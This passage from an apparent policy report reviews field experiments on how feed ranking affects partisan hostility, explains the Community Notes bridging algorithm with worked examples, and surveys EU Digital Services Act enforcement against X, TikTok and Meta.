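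In a hypothetical example, a man follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. Through the ranked feed, he discovers and follows ten activists who each post five times a day. If he then turns ranking off, his chronological feed contains 150 posts a day, a third of them from accounts that ranking helped him find. A researcher who measured only the effect of turning ranking off would miss this influence.

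The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody in the experiment turned ranking on and later turned it off, so the researchers had to infer that its effects persisted by comparing two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to what they read, perhaps because they like more control. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. Like Meta, X could have changed its ranking during the study without telling anyone.

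Affective polarization did not change when people turned ranking on or when they turned it off. An index that combined it with party loyalty changed by −0.004 standard deviations in the first case and 0.002 in the second. Judging by the published p-values, the margin of error was at most about 0.04 in both cases. Persistence can't explain this result, because people who newly turned ranking on didn't come to dislike their opponents more either.

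Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings about the parties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Or the extra conservative posts may have changed minds about particular issues without being especially hostile. The team classified posts by political leaning and type of author, not by tone. Milli and colleagues' audit of the same platform a few months earlier found more hostility in the ranked feed, and people felt worse about the other side right after reading it. Those reactions may fade or be too small to add up to much over seven weeks.

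The direction of the shift in policy views could also depend on the time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the shift to a ranking that promotes engaging posts, which in this case happened to be more conservative. He says the same kind of ranking could amplify other views elsewhere.

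### Moving hostile posts up or down

The best way to test whether hostile posts make people dislike their opponents is to change how many of those posts people see and leave the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025.

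The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and approval of undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four features counted as targets. About a third of political posts were targets, and they made up 10.6% of everything people saw.

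After three days with normal feeds, the researchers ran two separate experiments for a week. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed the target posts far down the feeds of a random group, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added target posts that agreed with the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. This raised exposure by 23%. The researchers measured warmth towards the other party on a feeling thermometer, both in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer one after the study:

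| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth while using X | Effect on warmth after the study | 95% interval after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% fewer target posts | +3.2 degrees | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| 23% more target posts | −2.6 degrees | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals in the last column come close to zero, so neither result is very convincing alone. They are more convincing together because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants probably didn't guess what answers the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

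The extension also changed people's moods while they were using X. On a 100-point scale, those who saw fewer target posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, and those who saw more rated themselves angrier and sadder by similar amounts. Neither difference appeared in the survey after the study, so the effect on mood was probably short-lived. The effect on warmth lasted at least until the day after the experiment, but the researchers did not follow people for longer.

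Adding 23% more target posts had about as much effect as removing 91% of them. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that extra exposure may do more harm than reduced exposure does good. But the intervals are wide, and the two changes were not exact opposites, because the added posts always agreed with the reader's politics while the removed posts could come from either side.

People who saw fewer target posts did not use X significantly less, or like and repost significantly less. Target posts also did not attract more engagement than other political posts, which is some evidence against the view that engagement ranking favours hostility because hostility is engaging. But political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than non-political posts, so an engagement ranking could still show people more hostility by showing them more politics.

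The participants used X in a desktop browser, and their feeds had to be at least 5% political. People who use X mainly for sport would probably react less, because their feeds contain fewer of these posts to remove.

### Five rankings over six months

One week on one platform says little about the long run. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people. They also used a browser extension, and a control group kept the platforms' normal rankings. In the table, negative numbers in the third column mean less affective polarization, negative numbers in the last mean a worse experience, and asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05:

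| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.064* |
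| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

All five rankings had estimates in the hoped-for direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization.

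"Diverse Approval" is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, and it had the smallest estimated effect. But it relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value, which the team had not systematically checked. Stray also cautions in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* (Prosocial Ranking Challenge) that the experiment was too small to show which ranking worked best.

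The success of "Add News" is harder to explain. It did not improve people's knowledge of the news, so better information is probably not the reason. Levy's earlier experiment, in which Facebook users subscribed to news from the other side, also reduced affective polarization slightly.

#### How firm the result is

The headline result is a 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap, from an average of about 40 (p ≈ 0.06, 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1). The effect on the whole index, which also includes how comfortable people are with having friends from each party, did pass the usual 0.05 threshold. About half of the improvement on that index came from people cooling towards their own side rather than warming to the other, and neither change was statistically significant on its own.

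The number of outcomes raises another doubt. The project's registry entry, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, lists ten primary outcomes, from mental health to political knowledge. If a feed had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would still have a p-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Researchers can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence when they test more outcomes. The simplest method is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/10, or 0.005. The public registry entry does not mention such a correction, and Stray and colleagues do not report one.

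Based on the published standard errors, the p-value for polarization is about 0.02, which would fail both the stricter test and the more lenient kind of correction that Nyhan and colleagues used. The p-value for the worse reported experience is about 0.002, which would pass both. After correction, the evidence that these rankings made social media less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

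It is reasonable to give polarization special treatment because the researchers designed four of the five rankings to reduce it, but they did not single it out as the main outcome in the registry entry. The result seems promising, particularly since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but it needs to be replicated.

#### Other outcomes and dropout

The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or empathy with opponents. These outcomes matter at least as much as thermometer ratings, since making people a degree or two warmer toward opponents would achieve little if they remained just as tolerant of threats. Well-being did not change either. General trust in other people rose slightly, though this was a secondary outcome.

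The worse experience came mainly from two rankings, "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes", both of which added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. Users answered questions about whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing, and notes that the team had little chance to test its rankings on users first.

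The changes in time spent were small, and most rankings followed the pooled pattern of less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. The exception was "Diverse Approval", which reduced time on X by half a minute a day and had no clear effect on the other two platforms.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout did not differ significantly between the rankings and the control group, so it probably does not explain the result. But the findings apply best to unusually patient volunteers who use social media on a computer.

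When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the estimated effect on polarization shrank from −0.027 to −0.015 and was no longer statistically significant. X may therefore account for much of the effect, perhaps because people see more politics there. But the smaller sample made the estimate less precise, so the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

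### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things, and some of them barely changed how much hostility people saw:

| Experiment | Effect on hostile content | Effect on feelings towards opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | Less incivility on Facebook, but more politics on both | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | Uncivil share fell from 3.15% to 2.81% | No significant change |
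| Ranking switched on or off, X | Not measured | No significant change |
| Target posts lowered, X | Fell by 91% | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Target posts added, X | Rose by 23% | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Five rankings, three platforms | Varied by ranking | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller, but not significant alone |

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so a null result overall doesn't rule out that some changes helped and others did harm. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more political content, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled each other out.

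The experiment with like-minded sources had a different problem, which is that people with altered feeds saw only 15% fewer uncivil posts than people with normal feeds (about 7.2 a day compared with 8.4). In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a 91% cut in target posts warmed people's feelings toward opponents by 2.1 degrees. If the effect were proportional to the cut, a 15% cut would warm them by about a third of a degree, too little for even the very large Facebook sample to detect reliably. The two results could therefore both be right, though this calculation is rough because the two teams counted different kinds of posts on different platforms.

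Some evidence fits this explanation less well. People who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election no longer saw any of its hostile posts, yet their feelings about the other side hardly changed. They also lost their friends' posts and spent the time on other things, which may have offset any benefit. And Facebook showed most people little politics to begin with. Still, removing hostile content may not always make people warmer towards the other side.

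The positive results come from X during a presidential campaign, or from a mix of platforms that included X. Nobody has yet shown that targeting hostile posts works on Facebook alone, or in a non-election year. An experiment that moved the same kinds of posts lower in the feed on Facebook and X at the same time would show whether the platform or the type of change explains the difference in results.

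### How large the effects are

Stray and colleagues compare their result with a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues, who combined studies of many ways to reduce partisan dislike. Most of these were brief, such as a conversation, a quiz or a video. On the 100-point thermometer, the figures are:

| Change | Size in degrees |
|---|---|
| Average brief intervention, from Holliday and colleagues | 5.4 |
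| A week with fewer hostile posts, from Piccardi and colleagues | 2.1 |
| Up to six months of alternative rankings, from Stray and colleagues | 1.5 |
| Subscribing to the other side's news, from Levy | 1.0 |
| One year of the long-term American trend | 0.6 |

The two studies' results are only roughly comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured just warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties.

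Brief interventions have larger effects than feed changes, but those effects tend to wear off, and someone has to persuade people to take part. A platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it running. In Stray's experiment, a small effect persisted, but it was measured only while the altered feeds were running. He calls the effects of a ranking change permanent and potentially compounding, but his team did not test whether the effect would grow over several years or survive a return to the normal ranking.

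The gap has widened by about 24 degrees over four decades. A fall of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of that trend, or only a sixteenth of the increase. This would also be a one-time drop, so if the other causes of the trend continued at the same pace, the gap would return to its size before the drop within three years.

People also differ from one another far more than these feeds changed them. With an average difference of 1.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 35, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person with a normal feed about 51% of the time. No one would notice such a difference among their friends. Across tens of millions of users, it could still matter, for instance if it kept a few people from excusing violence, but there is no sign of that in the measures of support for violence.

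### From individual feeds to a whole platform

All these experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users. Nyhan and colleagues studied about 23,000 of the 231 million people who then used Facebook each month in the United States, or roughly one in 10,000. Everyone else kept posting, replying and sharing under the normal ranking.

Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment still saw the usual feeds on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, so changing the rankings on every device would probably have a larger effect. A platform-wide change would also reach people's friends. If those friends became less hostile, they might share fewer attacks, and everyone connected to them would see a little less hostility.

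A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let $d$ be the effect of changing one person's feed, and let $s$ be how far that person's feelings move for each degree that the feelings of the people around them move. If a platform changes everyone's feed, the total effect $T$ is

$$T = d + sT, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{d}{1 - s}$$

With a direct effect of 1.5 degrees, invented values of $s$ would give these totals:

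| Value of $s$ | Total effect |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.25 degrees |
| 0 | 1.5 degrees |
| 0.2 | 1.9 degrees |
| 0.5 | 3.0 degrees |

Nobody knows the real value. Stray and colleagues expect it to be positive, but people who post could learn to imitate the signs of constructiveness. A politician might open with a sympathetic personal story and then attack the other party as before. Nobody tried this in these experiments, since hardly anyone who posted had reason to know that the classifiers existed.

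Finding enough suitable posts is another problem. "Challenging Stereotypes" took posts from 413 accounts on X that often produced suitable material, and used them to replace a fifth of each participant's feed. That works for about 1,400 people, but if every user's feed drew on the same few hundred accounts, people might tire of them, and those accounts would gain enormous influence over political debate.

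The null results have the same limits. The Meta experiments show that changing a person's feed for three months had little effect on their feelings. They don't show that American politics would look the same if Facebook had never ranked posts by engagement, because politicians, news outlets and other users had already adapted to that ranking. To measure these wider effects, a platform could change the feeds of most users in some cities, a few users in others and nobody in the rest. If people whose own feeds hadn't changed became warmer towards their opponents in the cities where most of their neighbours' feeds had, $s$ would be positive.

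## Which changes to platform design does the evidence support?

Of the proposed changes, moving hostile political posts lower in the feed has the best support from field experiments, although it has a small effect on how people feel about the opposing party. Chronological feeds have not improved those feelings, and most other proposals have not yet been tested in a field experiment that measured hostility.

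| Change | Where it assumes hostility comes from | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological default | Engagement ranking | Field experiments, with no effect on feelings |
| Less weight on replies and shares | Engagement ranking | Company tests, with no public figures on hostility |
| Hostile posts ranked lower | Exposure to hostile posts, whatever their origin | Field experiments, with small improvements |
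| Bridging-based ranking | Ranking that rewards appeal to one side | A field experiment using predicted approval, with no significant effect |
| Ranking by stated values | Ranking by what people react to, not what they value | Single-session experiments that did not measure hostility |
| Feeds chosen by users | One ranking for everyone | Experiments that assigned feeds, so no test of choice |
| Limits on quotes and replies | Network structure | X's own account of a related change |

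Researchers have tested two more ideas, hiding repost counts and favouring posts with few reposts, but only on simulated users. Neither brought the parties closer together.

### Changing the order of the feed

A chronological default would leave ranking off until the user turned it on. The evidence doesn't support it as a remedy for hostility. Twitter's chronological feed contained fewer attacks on the other side, but switching people to chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X didn't change their affective polarization, and those on Facebook and Instagram spent much less time on the platforms. A default might have even less effect, because users could turn ranking back on. It would still give people more control, which is a reasonable aim.

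A limit on posts per account could offset the advantage that chronological feeds give to frequent posters, who tend to be more hostile. The redesigned Bluesky feed included a similar limit for political posts. In Kellogg Insight, William Brady says that reducing the influence of extreme users gives people a more equal voice without a top-down decision about content. That is attractive, but his feed also ranked toxic posts lower, so the experiment can't isolate the limit's effect.

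Platforms could instead keep engagement ranking and give less weight to replies and shares. In the earlier road-post example, cutting the weight on a reply from 5 to 1 put the good news ahead of the attack. This change takes little work and needs no classifier. Most of the evidence for it comes from companies, through Facebook's change for political posts and Nikita Bier's admission about replies on X. Neither company has released figures that would let outsiders check the effect on hostility.

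The main drawback of giving replies less weight in ranking is that people also use them to congratulate, console and help one another, so requests for advice would be ranked lower along with arguments. Other signals would also count for more. A platform that replaced replies with viewing time might end up favouring videos that anger people without prompting them to reply.

Downranking targets hostile posts more directly. A classifier labels them and the platform moves them further down the feed, where people can still find them. Because people then see less hostility, this could help whether the hostility comes from the ranking, the network or the users. On X, a week of downranking warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree feeling thermometer, with no significant loss of engagement.

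In the six-month experiment, ranking constructive posts higher significantly reduced affective polarization only when the algorithm also ranked toxic posts lower. Stray and colleagues suggest that downranking some content may therefore be important, but note that the results with and without downranking were not statistically distinguishable. The main drawback of downranking is that it relies on a classifier, which someone has to design and which will make mistakes.

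### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging-based ranking avoids some of this difficulty because it ranks posts by whether people on opposing sides both value them, rather than by whether they are hostile. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest method, which scores each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. A post that 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans approve of would score 30, and would rank below a post with 55% and 50% approval, which would score 50. This method only works if the platform knows who belongs to which group.

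Community Notes, a feature of X that began as Twitter's Birdwatch, infers people's viewpoints from their ratings. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which let whichever side supplied most of the raters get its way. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

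$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the baseline, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater intercept, or how lenient this rater is.
- $i_n$ is the note intercept, or how helpful people find the note once the other terms have explained what they can.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors, which place the rater and the note on a single line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

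Nobody tells the algorithm who is on the left or the right. It searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, and people who rate notes alike end up close together on the line. More precisely, it minimizes

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part is the prediction error, and the rest is a penalty for large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. Only a note that people with different viewpoints find helpful gets a high intercept. After a first round, the algorithm drops raters who often disagreed with the provisional outcomes and fits the model again. A note appears publicly if its intercept is at least 0.40, counts as "not helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise needs more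 ratings.

In an invented example, 80 raters are on the left, at −1 on the viewpoint line, and 20 are on the right, at +1. The baseline is 0.3 and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. Without the penalties, the best fit is:

| | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | All raters | Note intercept | Viewpoint factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
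| Note B | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.3 | −0.4 | No |

For note B, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.4) = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.2 for raters on the right. Both predictions match the ratings. The viewpoint term accounts for much of the note's popularity on the left, which leaves an intercept of only 0.3. The old 84% rule would have shown note B but not note A.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) point out in *Two Fault Lines* that recommender systems often use the same equation for the opposite purpose. A recommender would use the viewpoint term to show note B to people on the left, whereas Community Notes uses it to discount their support.

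The penalties make the system cautious. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the note intercept is approximately

$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 9}$$

where $k$ is the number of ratings and $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which they exceed what the other terms predict. A note with an average of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an average of 0.45 needs 72. A favourable rating can even lower the score of a note near the threshold if the model expected that rater to like it, because the rating raises the count while adding little to the total.

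X publishes only 9% of proposed Community Notes, and those that are published appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has at least as much support, on several measures, as notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this method published 35,945 additional notes, but it published the notes that X also published a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

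The published notes appeal to both sides more than notes chosen by simpler rules. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that the bridging method raised perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a separate test on Twitter, people who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts they were attached to. These results support using notes to correct misleading posts, but neither test measured hostility.

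### What a feed would lose

Community Notes asks every rater the same question, but a platform ranking a feed mostly has likes, replies and viewing time. These can mean many things and come largely from people who already follow the author. If hardly any of the author's political opponents have seen a post, the platform can't tell whether they would value it. It could show them more posts to find out, but some of those posts would attack them. It could also have a language model predict their reactions, as "Diverse Approval" did, but some predictions would be wrong.

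A feed also has to rank a post within minutes, whereas notes have historically appeared after about 80% of the post's engagement was over.

Mistakes would also do more harm in a bridged feed than in X's notes system. X still shows a post when a note on it fails to win cross-party support, but a bridged feed would show the post itself to fewer people if it failed the same test. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, compared with 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. A feed that worked this way could favor fraud warnings and posts about pets while hiding the subjects on which people most need to hear each other. Platforms could limit this effect by comparing political posts only with other posts on the same topic.

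Another limitation is placing viewpoints on a single line. Wojcik and colleagues did this because a second dimension barely improved predictions on their small early dataset. With 212.9 million ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, they found that X published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those most divisive. Some of the more divisive notes may have been less helpful. Still, a feed that recognizes only one division could overlook agreement between people who differ on another, such as a supporter and a critic of public health agencies who both vote Republican.

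Small groups could also lose out because their approval has little effect on a score that rewards broad appeal. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) examines a rule that might protect them when a platform chooses comments, called justified representation. Suppose a platform picks ten comments, and a tenth of its users all approve of the same comment, whether or not it was picked. The rule requires that at least one of those users approve of one of the ten. This guarantee is weak, but it stops the platform from ignoring such a group entirely.

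People would have more reason to manipulate a bridged feed than to manipulate notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a user called Shadow of Ezra who asked a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, although other ratings may have contributed. The review found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

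### Ranking by what people value

People could also tell the platform what they want to see. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed with a slider for each of 19 basic values, including tolerance, tradition and power. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets each slider between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

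$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j v_j$$

where $w_j$ is the slider setting and $v_j$ is the rating for value $j$.

In an invented example, a woman sets tolerance to 1, power to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about neighbours from both parties repairing a playground gets 4 for tolerance and 0 for power, so it scores 4. A post gloating about crushing the other party gets 0 for tolerance and 6 for power, so it scores −3. But a post calling everyone in the other party a bigot who can't accept people's differences might get 5 for tolerance and 2 for power, which would also give it a score of 4. The sliders can therefore raise the scores of hostile posts that appeal to values the user holds, even though they lower the scores of hostile posts that express values the user dislikes.

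Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell feeds ranked by particular values apart from X's own ranking. In one study, 141 people saw both feeds side by side and correctly picked the one ranked by a named value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second study, 250 people set the value sliders themselves. They recognized their feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed several. The order of posts in these feeds was almost unrelated to X's, and posts about other people's welfare gained more prominence than posts about personal success.

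These results show that people can steer a feed and notice the difference. Each study lasted one session and neither measured feelings towards opponents, so they don't establish that the feed reduces hostility or that anyone would keep using it. The system reordered posts that X had already selected, so it could not add civil posts that X had left out.

### Feeds that users choose

Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds and moderation tools built by others. Someone could choose a feed that filters out insults, and no company would have to impose its idea of civility on everyone.

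Letting users choose their feeds has a serious weakness as a remedy for partisan hostility, because Milli and colleagues found that people object mainly to hostility aimed at their own side. The people who most enjoy attacks on the other side are the least likely to choose a calmer feed, and they can still send abuse to those who do. The Bluesky experiment doesn't settle how much this matters, because the researchers assigned the feeds instead of letting users choose them.

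Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can turn a value up or down relative to other users, or mixing in posts that conflict with the user's values but still have broad appeal. Both would reduce the risk of filter bubbles but would also override some of what the user asked for.

### Limits on quotes and replies

If hostility comes from networks that bring strangers into contact over politics, reordering the feed deals with only part of it. A platform could also let authors turn off quotes, stop very large accounts from quoting very small ones, or limit how many strangers can reply to a post. In the earlier example, a woman complained about a school rule, and a mocking quote of her post brought her 50 replies from opponents. If she turned off quotes, the mocker could still post a screenshot, but readers would have to search for her post to reply. If one in ten of the 50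 did that, she would get 5 replies.

This would reduce hostile messages sent to opponents but perhaps not hostile posts about them, since the screenshot would still reach its audience. It might not improve how either side feels. The closest real example is X's decision to favour replies between mutual followers, but the company gave no figures that outsiders could check.

Such limits would also block useful contact. Voters need to be able to challenge a minister, and cross-party replies about schools or health insurance are often civil. A sensible version would protect private individuals but leave elected officials open to replies. An experiment should measure how many friendly exchanges the limits prevent, as well as how much abuse.

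### Who decides what counts as hostile

Most of these changes shift the power to judge posts to someone else, and none eliminates it. Downranking gives it to whoever designs the classifier, bridging gives it to raters and whoever sets the threshold, and sliders give it to users but rely on a language model to score the values. Someone who distrusts X or Meta has good reason to worry about all three. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups that platforms mistook their posts calling out racism or recounting abuse they had received for hate speech.

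A classifier may be politically biased, scoring the same insult differently depending on its target. Researchers can check for this by swapping the parties' names in thousands of posts and comparing the scores. Even a classifier that passed this test could affect one side more. In the German trending topics, accounts on the right were more often antagonizing than accounts on the left, so an even-handed rule would have ranked more of the right's posts lower. Publishing the rule and its error rates would help people tell unequal treatment from unequal behaviour, though it would not persuade everyone.

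Downranking might also bury justified anger, such as a furious post about a corrupt official or a police killing. Its defenders can reply that a platform can target threats and contempt without touching criticism. The experiment on X came close to this by moving only posts that combined several antidemocratic or hostile features. But threats and contempt are hard to separate from criticism, as Pournaki and Olbrich's disagreements over German tweets showed.

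Stray and colleagues say they wanted to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it. Yet the ranking that demoted toxic posts in their experiment also demoted moral outrage, which would include much justified anger. They did not test a ranking that demotes only insults and threats and leaves outrage alone.

### Whether people would accept the changes

Companies worry that a calmer feed would drive users away. This is a strong objection to chronological feeds but a weaker one to downranking, which reduced engagement little or not at all in the experiments. Brady argues in Kellogg Insight that the focus on short-term engagement is reaching diminishing returns, and says there are signs that people are using social media less than they did a year earlier. A company could accept users spending slightly less time on its platform now if that kept them from leaving later, but no experiment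 has lasted long enough to show that it would.

In a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. Companies have reason to care most about these users because they see the most advertisements. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users come to like the algorithm as they adapt to it, but people who already liked algorithmic feeds may use social media more.

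In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 51% to 30%, while older adults strongly preferred chronological feeds.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov asked about each system separately, 76% of Americans called chronological order a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both. This overlap supports offering an easy switch between the two feeds more than it supports removing either one. These polls were about how platforms should order posts, so they don't show whether people would accept a ranking that showed them fewer attacks on the other party.

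## What the law can require of platforms

The European Union can already require the largest platforms to explain how they rank content, offer an alternative feed, reduce certain risks and share data with researchers. Governments in the United States can do much less, because the Constitution protects many of the platforms' decisions about what to show people. In both places, the evidence on partisan hostility better supports requiring platforms to test their feeds and disclose the results than ordering them to make users less hostile.

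### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU passed the Digital Services Act in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large". In the text published by the Council of the EU, five articles bear on ranking:

| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms generally | Explain in plain language the main criteria behind recommendations, and why some matter more than others |
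| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms | Give data to regulators and to researchers who qualify |

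Article 27 does not require companies to disclose numerical weights. A company can comply by explaining that predicted replies matter a great deal and why, but readers of that explanation will still not know how much hostility they see because of the formula.

In Article 38, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed would normally satisfy the article, and so would showing everyone the same list of the platform's most popular posts, even though popular posts on Bluesky were more toxic than ordinary ones. The article also lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default, so people have to choose the alternative, which won't necessarily be calmer.

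Articles 34 and 35 go further because they cover the risks a platform poses to society. These include "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and a company must consider how its recommender systems influence them. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What the Commission has done so far

Since December 2023, the European Commission has been investigating how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about these systems and ordered X to keep records of that year's changes to its algorithms (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). It extended the investigation a year later (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

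In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches, the first fine under the Act for a very large platform. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes these as misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to research. The public can read the decision only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. The Commission generally keeps the evidence in these cases confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much proof it requires.

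The European Commission's strongest action on ranking so far has concerned mental health. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm that endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations could do to users' well-being. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok needs to change its basic design, including its recommender system. In July the Commission announced a similar finding against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

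In November the European Commission objected more specifically to how TikTok's ranking responds to users' behavior. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that this can harm people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes that an investigation of the same effect on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

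In these announcements, the Commission does not accuse any platform of making partisans more hostile. Its reasoning about TikTok could also apply to partisan hostility, since Nikita Bier has admitted that angry replies on X led people to see more ragebait. But the Commission would have to explain why showing people more ragebait damages civic discourse, which is harder than explaining why a stream of videos about self-loathing is bad for a teenager.

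### Does partisan hostility count as a systemic risk?

Article 34 doesn't mention partisan hostility. CMPF, a research centre at the European University Institute, points out that the Act doesn't expressly define "systemic risk". In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, Griffin (2025) describes the values the Act protects as vaguely defined and contestable.

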